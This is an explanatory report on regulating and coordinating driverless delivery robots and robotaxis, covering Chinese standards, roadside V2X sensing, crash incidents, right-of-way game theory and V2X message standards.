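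The measures also require every delivery vehicle to have a named, licensed driver, who may work remotely and receives any penalty for a violation. The authorities must withdraw a vehicle's permit for serious offences such as running a red light, which Starship's robot did in Tallinn.

### What changed in 2026

The Ministry of Public Security's first national standard for automated vehicles on test and demonstration roads, GA/T 2388-2026, took effect on 1 July 2026. 驿站珍珍 (2026) reports in *全国首部无人车“交规”实施，淘汰赛开始* that the standard limits low-speed delivery vehicles to 20 km/h in non-motor lanes and 30 km/h on main roads. It bars them from expressways. Existing vehicles have until 1 August 2027 to comply.

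| Rule or practice | Where delivery vehicles travel | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing zone, 2021 | Non-motor lanes only | 15 km/h |
| Beijing, 2023 | Non-motor lanes, or the next motor lane past an obstruction | 15 km/h |
| National standard, 2026, as reported | Non-motor lanes and side roads | 20 km/h |
| | Main roads | 30 km/h |
| Meituan's vans in Shenzhen, 2026 | Approved roads, but not expressways | 50 km/h |

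The Shenzhen figure comes from 陈 (2026), *从配送十几箱水果到三四条轮胎 无人配送车驶入深圳街头日常*, published after the standard took effect. The vans may fall into a different category from the "low-speed" vehicles, or Shenzhen may not be applying the standard's limits, which are only recommended. 黄 (2026) explains in *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？* that police can use the standard to judge whether a vehicle complies but cannot issue a fine under it, and that Chinese law still does not settle whether a delivery vehicle is a motor vehicle.

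Beijing does not appear to have raised its 15 km/h cap. Shenzhen's approach brings the vehicles closer to the speed of cars, while Beijing's keeps them closer to the speed of cyclists. A van has 11 times as much kinetic energy at 50 km/h as at 15 km/h, so Beijing's choice is better wherever the vehicle shares a lane with bicycles.

刘 (2026) reports in *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* that China has no unified rules yet for how delivery vehicles should mix with human-driven traffic or exchange data. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law could eventually provide binding rules. The draft published in August has nine articles on automated driving, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a reference list.

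### From a roadside sensor to a car's brakes

The zone links vehicles, roads, cloud computing, networks and maps on one platform, according to the news agency UNB. Systems of this kind generally work in six steps:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar on poles watch a junction from above, where a parked van hides less than it does from a car.
2. A roadside computer detects each road user, estimates its position, size and speed, and tracks it.
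3. The traffic-light controller supplies the colour of each signal and the time until it changes.
4. A radio unit sends this information to nearby vehicles, and a network carries a copy to the cloud platform.
5. The platform places data from many junctions on one detailed map, so it can also send warnings about hazards further ahead, such as roadworks.
6. The car's software matches the roadside objects with those its own sensors have found, and adds any it has missed.

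Roadside sensors would help most at blind spots, such as the space behind a parked van. If a sensor detects a hidden robot three seconds before the robot reaches the path of a car travelling at 30 mph, the car is 40 metres away and needs 37 metres to stop gently. The roadside system therefore has about a quarter of a second to process the image and send the message. After a longer delay the car would have to brake harder, but even after a full second it would be 27 metres away, which is enough for a hard stop.

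Accuracy matters as much as delay. If the roadside computer places a delivery vehicle two metres from its true position, the car's software may treat the vehicle as two objects or put it in the wrong lane. The roadside computer must also classify objects correctly. If it labels a waiting robot as a box, it sends the car the same error that may have contributed to the West Hollywood collision.

### Which vehicles receive the data

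Beijing's draft test standard for automated passenger cars, 北京市市场监督管理局's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, includes tests of vehicle-to-cloud communication and the security of V2X messages. Passing these tests shows that a car can exchange data, but not that it uses roadside data to decide when to brake.

According to Xinhua's *'달리는 기술' 넘어 '편리한 일상'으로...中, 자율주행 상용화 '본궤도'* (2026), 20 pilot cities across China have installed more than 60,000 sets of equipment serving over 100,000 vehicles, and authorities have issued just over 20,000 test plates in total. Most of the vehicles served are therefore probably ordinary connected cars and buses with human drivers.

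Under the 2023 measures, each delivery vehicle must continuously send the zone's supervision platform its position, speed, direction, control mode, exterior video and the state of its lights and horn. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport does not require the vehicles to receive roadside data, although the measures mention network connections among the conditions a vehicle may be designed to depend on. Delivery vehicles therefore probably send data to the platform without receiving much in return.

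Even this one-way link could help robotaxis. The platform tracks every delivery vehicle and could send its position to nearby cars, which could then identify a stationary box in the road as a delivery vehicle that may move off. The vehicles do not have to report their planned route, but the state of their indicators would help cars predict where they will go. No public document appears to show that the zone forwards this information.

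### Does the roadside system make streets safer?

The zone does not appear to have published crash rates for vehicles with and without roadside data. The figure of 70 million kilometres comes from a state-run newspaper, which calls them "safe" without giving a number of crashes. Hao writes in the state-run *China Daily* that driverless minibuses "seamlessly interact" with delivery vehicles, but offers no measurements.

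Research on roadside sensing is mostly about detection. In *Intelligent Perception System for Vehicle-Road Cooperation*, Chen (2022) combined lidar data from a vehicle and the roadside and concluded from test scenarios that this works better than the vehicle's data alone. Chen designed both the system and the scenarios, so the evaluation was not independent. *Framework for Quality Evaluation of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors* (2023) proposes scoring such systems on accuracy, delay and reliability, and *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies a test method to three commercial products. A city could use these methods to choose equipment, but good detection prevents a crash only if a vehicle receives the roadside system's message in time and responds to it.

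The zone's administrators could measure how the data feed affects safety by switching it on and off in alternate weeks at the same junctions. They could then compare how often cars braked hard or passed with a short post-encroachment time, which is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

### Incidents with delivery vehicles

China had more than 55,000 driverless delivery vehicles by mid-2026, nearly double the number a year earlier, according to 刘. The most serious recent crash reported in the Chinese press happened in Qingdao on 22 June 2026, when a driverless Neolix van hit the back of a Tesla waiting at traffic lights and pushed it into a small truck, injuring the Tesla driver's head (熊, 2026, *无人送货车导致连续追尾，带出太多问题*). Neolix accepted full blame.

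The van's insurance was inadequate too. According to 孔 (2026) in *无人车追尾事故敲响新业态治理警钟*, it had 3 million yuan of public liability cover, a type meant for places such as business parks and shopping centres, while Qingdao required a 5 million yuan policy for road operation. Officials had checked the paperwork but hadn't noticed that the policy was the wrong kind. Beijing requires only 3 million yuan per vehicle, although its vehicles are slower and mostly keep out of car lanes.

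On 31 August 2026, a Zelos delivery vehicle in Xi'an pulled out of a queue of traffic during the school rush, drove along the wrong side of the road and blocked a bus. Zelos first blamed a route-setting error, according to 马 (2026) in *西安一无人配送车高峰期逆行挡停公交车*. The same month, a delivery vehicle in Guangdong drove into a roadworks trench and overturned, according to 快科技's *人工智能“踩大坑”！无人驾驶配送车一路直行* (2026), which relies on a video posted online.

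Roadside data would probably have helped most in the last two cases. A cloud platform can send out the location of a trench, and it can use a vehicle's position and direction to detect when the vehicle is on the wrong side of the road. In Qingdao the stationary Tesla was in plain view, so the van either failed to detect it or failed to respond. A roadside message would have helped only if the van had failed to detect the car.

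None of these incidents happened in the Beijing zone, and no collision between a robotaxi and a delivery vehicle there is publicly known. This is weak evidence of safety, because the 2023 measures do not require anyone to publish crash reports. Operators must report crashes to the authorities, which must send the police a written report within 24 hours.

Shenzhen publishes more crash data. Its industry association reported 0.35 crashes per 10,000 km for delivery and similar vehicles in July 2026, over about 200,000 km, according to 虎嗅网's *节约成本数百万，无人车带来的麻烦谁买单？* (2026). That equals 35 crashes per million kilometres, about 14 times the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the US cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, though the article calls the result impressive. The comparison is unfair to the vans if Shenzhen counts every minor collision. The true rate could be between 14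 and 72 per million kilometres, because the month's figure rests on only about seven crashes.

The same report found that the vehicles complied with the rules in 91.8 percent of their operation. Typical violations were leaving the approved route, speeding and driving at forbidden hours. Most of the 60 public complaints were about parking.

### The cost, and the case against depending on the road

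A 2024 tender to extend Beijing's system of roadside equipment put the investment at about 10 billion yuan for roughly 6,000 junctions, or about 1.7 million yuan each. According to 刘, a delivery vehicle costs about 2,500 yuan a month over three years, or 90,000 yuan in all. Equipping one junction therefore costs as much as about 18 delivery vehicles, before any repairs or software updates.

The equipment can also become outdated. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists new national specifications and test methods for roadside computers that take effect in February 2027, more than two years after Beijing finished equipping its 600 square kilometres. The computers already installed there may not meet the new specifications.

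Robotaxi companies have good reasons to build cars that can drive safely without roadside sensors. Feng Yincheng, who manages DiDi's driverless service in Guangzhou, told Xinhua that the car's 33 sensors let it respond to complex situations and adjust its own driving strategy. A car that needed roadside sensors could work only where a city had installed and maintained them, so Baidu, whose robotaxis run without staff on board in 22 Chinese cities according to 虎嗅网, would have to wait for each city. A power cut or cyberattack could also affect every car at a junction at once. After a crash caused by wrong roadside data, the company and the city could each blame the other.

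Supporters of roadside sensing can reply that no sensor on a car sees through a parked van. The two positions are compatible if the car uses roadside data only to become more cautious. It would brake when the roadside system reports a hidden robot, but it would not speed up when the system reports nothing, because the equipment might have failed. The city's spending would then reduce crashes but not journey times. False alarms would also make cars brake unnecessarily, which could cause rear-end crashes.

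### What other cities could copy

Beijing and Shenzhen both require companies to share data as a condition of using the road. The operators in both cities are rivals, so competition is not the main obstacle to sharing data. According to 陈, Shenzhen had about 1,300 delivery and similar vehicles from more than ten companies by mid-2026, and each vehicle needs an identification code and a link to the government's platform.

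American cities have less power to do this. Los Angeles issues permits for delivery robots, but California regulates robotaxis, so the city cannot demand data from both. In Pennsylvania, PennDOT authorizes both delivery robots and robotaxis, and would be the obvious host for a shared platform if legislators gave it that task.

A city could benefit from equipping less than 600 square kilometres. Broadcasting the state of the traffic lights, which might have prevented the Tallinn crash, is a sensible first step because the signal controller already has that information, so no camera is needed. Sensors at a few busy crossings could then record how often robotaxis and delivery robots meet and how closely they pass, so the city would not have to wait for either company to release its logs.

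Beijing's lane rule would be harder to copy because it relies on wide non-motor lanes. A 1.1-metre-wide vehicle would leave only about 40 centimetres in a five-foot American bike lane. The continuous exterior video would also meet resistance. 环球网 quotes legal expert Feng Jue as saying that operators should anonymize location and image data and collect only what a delivery needs. A city could ask for only positions and speeds, which would be enough to warn a robotaxi that a delivery vehicle is in its path.

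## How a car and a robot could agree who goes first

Even if a roadside system like Beijing's gave a car and a robot each other's exact positions, one of them would still have to go first. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents this kind of problem as a table with two choices for each side. The numbers here are illustrative delays in seconds, with a collision counted as 1,000 seconds for each machine.

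| | Robot goes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | Collision: 1,000 each | Car 0, robot 5 |
| Car waits | Car 5, robot 0 | Stand-off: 10 each |

The game has two stable outcomes, car first and robot first. In each, neither machine could do better by changing only its own choice. But nothing in the table favours one outcome over the other, so machines that choose separately may reach neither. If both wait, they face the same choice again, and if both go, they collide.

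Suppose p is the chance that the car will go. The robot's expected loss is 1,000p if it goes and 5p + 10(1 − p) if it waits, so it should go only if p is below about 1 percent. The same calculation applies to the car. If each machine went at random one time in a hundred, both would wait 98 percent of the time. They would need about 50 rounds on average before either moved, and one stand-off in 200 would end in a collision.

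The threshold depends on how large a loss the software assigns to a collision. If the car's planner counts hitting a plastic box as a loss of only 100 seconds, going is worthwhile even when the chance that the robot will go is nearly 10 percent.

If a car and a robot follow the same rule, each can predict which of them will go first. Under Pennsylvania's rule, a turning car yields to a robot that is lawfully in the crosswalk. Arizona's rule, under which the robot yields, would work just as well. But if the robot followed Arizona's rule and the car followed Pennsylvania's, both would wait, and if the rules were swapped, both would go. The two machines must also have the same facts, such as the colour of the signal, which the Tallinn robot misread.

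### Why better prediction does not end a stand-off

A robot can get stuck even among people who are willing to let it through. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot stops because its surroundings are so complex that its planning software rates every path forward as unsafe. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explained that this happens because the software predicts each person's path separately, with a margin of uncertainty that grows the further ahead it looks, until the margins cover the whole floor within a few seconds of predicted movement.

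Trautman showed that predicting people's paths more accurately is not enough to get a robot through a crowd. If three people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, it will find no gap even if it knows their paths exactly, because the gap opens only when they make room. His alternative was software that jointly predicts how people and the robot will move to avoid each other. He tested it in a university dining hall at peak hours, in a study that recorded 488 runs. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version with it, which did about as well as human remote operators.

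A car and a robot can both stop and wait for each other. This can happen when the robot's software assumes that the car will hold its speed, so no crossing looks safe, while the car's software assumes that the robot may enter the road at any moment. 5GAA's *Incorporation of uncrewed ground robots in ITS* (2024), a report by an association of car and telecommunications companies, describes a partial example from Estonia, where drivers stopped at a crosswalk without lights to let a delivery robot cross. The robot did not move, and after a short wait they drove on. Driverless cars can also obstruct each other. In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park honked at one another at night until the company changed the software. The cars were all in one fleet, so a common owner does not guarantee coordination.

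In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) steered robots around areas of a crowd where they were likely to get stuck, and cut the rate of freezing by more than 80 percent in difficult tests. Detours are little help at a crosswalk, though, where there may be only one legal way across the road. Trautman's approach is also riskier there. A slow robot that wrongly expects a diner to step aside bumps a leg, but one that wrongly expects a car to make room may be hit at 30 mph. A robot at the kerb therefore needs evidence that the particular car approaching is yielding.

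### Signals that need no radio

The best evidence that a car will yield is its movement. A car that brakes gently from 30 mph loses more than a fifth of its speed in the first second, which a robot's radar can measure. If it sets off only after detecting that change, the braking serves as the car's agreement to let the robot go first. But the robot must then wait for every approaching car to slow, and some human drivers will not.

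The robot can also make its plans clearer to the car by waiting well behind the kerb. From 2 metres back, it needs 1.2 seconds to reach the road, which gives a car at 30 mph 16 metres more warning than if the robot started from the edge. At about 20 crossings per delivery, the extra distance would add about 24 seconds to a trip. Waiting there also gives the robot more time to confirm the signal. Some pavements are too narrow for this, and the robot must not block a ramp that a wheelchair user needs.

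Once a robot enters the road, it should keep a steady speed unless stopping would prevent a collision, because the robot in West Hollywood stopped and restarted before the crash.

Lights are harder to read at a distance. In a camera image like the one in the Tallinn example, a 10 cm lamp 40 metres away covers about 3 pixels. The body of a Starship robot covers about 17, so a car's software could locate the robot before it could read the lamp. A standard reflective pattern could help the software recognise that a box on the pavement is a robot and can move, although someone could stick the same pattern on a litter bin as a prank.

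Research on such signals has focused on human readers. *Road vehicles*, guidance published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2025, covers visual signals from automated vehicles to other road users. In *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand Its Driving*, Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020) had 13 people walk near a robotic wheelchair with a top speed of 1 metre a second. When a rider was steering, in 5.5 percent of encounters participants did not understand what the wheelchair would do. This rose to 22.5 percent when it appeared to drive itself but an experimenter was secretly deciding when it gave way. Liu and colleagues recommended that a vehicle make clear what it will do between 0.5 and 6.5 seconds after a pedestrian starts looking at it. The upper limit suits a slow wheelchair better than a car, which covers 87 metres in 6.5 seconds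 at 30 mph.

### What a radio message would contain

V2X messages could give a robot the evidence it needs sooner and from further away. The simplest kind gives the sender's position. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, calls its version the Cooperative Awareness Message. It includes the type of sender, an identifier, latitude, longitude, speed and heading. The American equivalent is the Basic Safety Message, which each vehicle broadcasts frequently in all directions, according to ScooterLab (2026).

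A position message does not show what the sender will do next. The standard J3216, from the engineers' association SAE, defines four classes of cooperation: sharing status, sharing intent, seeking agreement and following instructions. Sharing status, such as position, leaves open who goes first. Sharing intent makes the other machine's choice easier to predict, and an agreement settles who goes first if both machines keep to it.

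5GAA proposes an agreement procedure for crosswalks without lights:

1. The robot broadcasts a request to cross.
2. Approaching cars accept or refuse.
3. Cars that accept adjust their speed and tell nearby vehicles.
4. The robot sets off once it has enough acceptances for the number of lanes, and checks again before it passes in front of each car.
5. It reports when it is clear, and the cars move off.

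For this to work, 5GAA sets targets of a 300-metre range, a delay of at most 200 milliseconds, delivery of 99.9 percent of messages and a position error of at most 0.2 metres. The range is generous, since a car at 30 mph takes 22 seconds to cover 300 metres. The car travels 2.7 metres during a 200-millisecond delay. Position accuracy is the hard part, because a small error can make a robot waiting at the kerb appear to be in the middle of a lane. Ordinary satellite positioning is often wrong by several metres, so the robot would have to correct it by matching its sensor data to a map.

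### Which standards cover delivery robots

| Standard | Purpose | Coverage of delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J2735 | Defines US messages, including one for vehicles and one for people outside them | No category, so a robot would have to send "unknown" |
| SAE J3216 | Names the four classes of cooperation | Written for motor vehicles, and defines terms only |
| ETSI awareness messages | Give positions of vehicles and vulnerable road users | No category, and robots do not count as vulnerable road users |
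| ETSI manoeuvre message | Lets vehicles coordinate their movements | Designed around vehicles |
| ISO 4448 | Sets out how robots should operate in public areas | Yes, but much of it is still in development |

A robot that sends its type as "unknown" doesn't tell a car that it is a robot, just as the label "inanimate object" didn't in West Hollywood. 5GAA recommends adding a robot category to the existing messages and changing the standards to let robots send them. It considers a new message slower to standardize, and cars would have to be programmed to interpret it.

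Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026), in *Multi-Robot Coordination in V2X Environments*, propose a new message for robots. It adds the robot's category, job, progress, battery level and control mode. A car could use the control mode to determine whether a person is steering the robot. They argue that adding this information to existing messages would overload them. For a crosswalk, 5GAA's simpler approach seems better, because a car needs little more than the robot's type, position and intention.

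The first part of ISO 4448, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), covers both automated cars that load or unload at the kerb and robots that move among pedestrians. ISO expects cities to need regional systems that schedule vehicles at the kerb. These would operate above the level of individual fleets, and a traffic authority would oversee them. ISO observes that cars and robots generally operate on opposite sides of the kerb. They meet where a robot crosses to the other side, and none of the standard's planned parts is mainly about these crossings.

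Progress on the standards has been slow. Work on Part 2, which covers operational concepts, began in October 2025, according to *Intelligent transport systems*, a page from the German standards body DIN. ISO registered Part 3, on anticipating risks along a journey, in May 2026. Parts 7 and 8, on how robots should behave on pavements and signal to people, were only proposals in May 2024.

### Tests of robots with radios

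The closest thing to a working example is a robot that directs pedestrians. *ROBOPOL* (Arockiasamy, Comeca and colleagues, 2025) describes this "robot policeman" at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. It is a humanoid robot 165 cm tall, with a radio that has a range of 400 metres and a camera that tracks pedestrians up to 10 metres away. Its software treats anyone facing the robot as intending to cross.

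The robot receives position messages from approaching vehicles and calculates when each will enter a square danger zone, 30 metres on a side, around the crossing. If a vehicle is due to enter within five seconds, the robot raises a hand, tells the pedestrian to stop and sends the vehicle a warning that someone is in front. When the vehicle has left the zone, the robot waves the pedestrian across.

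In eight trials with a rider on a connected e-bike, the robot always gave the stop signal before the bike reached the zone, at an average of 16 metres from its edge. Arockiasamy and colleagues present this distance as evidence of reliable early detection, but it mostly follows from the five-second threshold they set. The bike averaged 3.4 metres a second as it entered the zone, so it would cover about 17 metres in five seconds. The trials show that the messages arrived and the robot responded in good visibility and light traffic, but not how an automated car would respond, because the warning only appeared on the rider's display.

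The robot also reversed the legal priority. Although the site was a pedestrian-priority area, the pedestrian waited for the bike, for nine seconds on average. This way of deciding who goes first is safe but one-sided.

Arockiasamy and Vinel then tested messages between two robots, the humanoid and a four-legged one that escorted a pedestrian across. Over five trials, the command to take up position arrived in 0.074 seconds on average, and the command to start the escort in 0.129 seconds. A car at 30 mph would travel between 1 and 2 metres during those delays. The second delay varied so much that at least one of the five commands must have taken longer than 5GAA's limit of 0.2 seconds. The tests involved no live traffic, and Arockiasamy and Vinel leave coordination between robots and vehicles to future work.

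Delivery robots have been studied less. Ning, Bied and Vinel (2025), in *Demo*, presented a delivery system that links a robot, an aerial vehicle and a ground vehicle by V2X. From 2021 to 2022, Vinnova's *3GPP Delivery Robots*, a Swedish project led by the telecommunications company Ericsson, studied how far sensors outside a delivery robot could replace those on board. Neither appears to have published the delay, range or position error of a delivery robot that broadcasts to cars. Until someone does, 5GAA's targets and the Karlsruhe measurements are the best available guide.

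### Where radio could fail

If one car in ten and one robot in ten had compatible radios, only one car-robot meeting in a hundred would benefit. The agreement procedure is more demanding because every approaching car has to accept. Even if half of all vehicles had radios, four approaching cars would all have them only one time in sixteen.

Supporters can answer that a handful of companies own the robotaxis and delivery robots. In Los Angeles, an agreement between Waymo, Serve and Coco would cover nearly every encounter between a robotaxi and a delivery robot, even if few private cars took part. Robots could also report people who carry no radio. In Arockiasamy and Vinel's simulation of nine junctions with a robot at each, pedestrians were within range of a robot for 17 to 18 percent of their walking time, mostly near the junctions.

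Someone could broadcast messages from an imaginary robot to make cars brake, or send a robot a false acceptance. The usual defence is a digital signature, backed by a certificate showing that the sender is an approved device. 5GAA's *C-V2X in action* describes work on a common certificate policy, so that equipment from different makers can trust each other's messages. A signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are correct, since a robot with a faulty position estimate would still sign the wrong position.

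A car can limit the damage from unreliable messages by using them only to become more cautious, as it should with roadside data. A robot should not enter the road just because a car has agreed to let it go first. It should also check that the car is slowing.

A lost request or acceptance is not a safety risk, because the robot stays put until it has an agreement. 5GAA argues from this that lost messages are not a safety risk, but it also lets a car withdraw its acceptance, for example to make way for an ambulance. If that message is lost, the robot may roll out in front of a moving car. The robot's second check before passing each car reduces the danger. A firmer rule would bar cars from withdrawing once the robot has left the kerb.

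In the Karlsruhe tests, robots were programmed to go to a safe position and wait if they stopped receiving commands. A delivery robot in the middle of a lane has no safe position to wait in, so it should finish crossing if its sensors show that it can.

A robot that broadcast continuously would reveal where it stopped, and so which homes were receiving deliveries. The ETSI security rules that Arockiasamy and Vinel adopt replace a fixed identity with pseudonyms, but these hide less if only one robot is on the street. 5GAA suggests, mainly to save radio capacity, that robots broadcast only in conditions such as crossing a street or when a collision is likely. This would also protect customers' privacy, since a robot would not broadcast at the door.

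A company may be reluctant to share position data because competitors could use it to map its routes or count its fleet. Beijing and Shenzhen require companies to share data as a condition of using the road. Where no authority can require this, 5GAA proposes that robot operators send their robots' positions to an intermediary over the mobile networks they already use. The intermediary would pass the positions on to vehicles and roadside equipment, and could delete them within seconds. The robots would need no new radio, but the extra steps would add delay.

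The companies also have less to disagree about than their rivalry suggests. In the table, they disagree only about who loses five seconds, and either order is much better for both than a stand-off or a crash. But if a robot company knew that cars always accept requests for priority, it might have its robots make one every time. The order should therefore be set by law, and the cars and robots should use messages only to confirm it.

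### A hotline between control rooms

Waymo's remote agents could resolve some stand-offs by telephone, at almost no cost, if they had a shared list of staffed numbers for reaching the robots' supervisors. When a car had been facing a robot for half a minute, an agent could read the robot's identification number through the car's cameras, call its operator and ask the supervisor to hold it still. The agent would then advise the car to proceed. Pennsylvania and Estonia already require robots to display a telephone number, but an agent needs one that a supervisor will answer at once.

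The number of calls would be manageable. If one in 1,000 meetings led to a call, Los Angeles would have two calls a year using the low guess for the number of meetings there, and about two a day using the high guess. No operator appears to have announced such a line.

A call between control rooms would come too late to prevent an imminent collision, but it could prevent a later one if operators also used the line to share dangerous places. After the Tallinn crash, Starship kept its robots away from the junction, but another company's robots could have kept crossing there. A call would have warned that company's operators the same evening.
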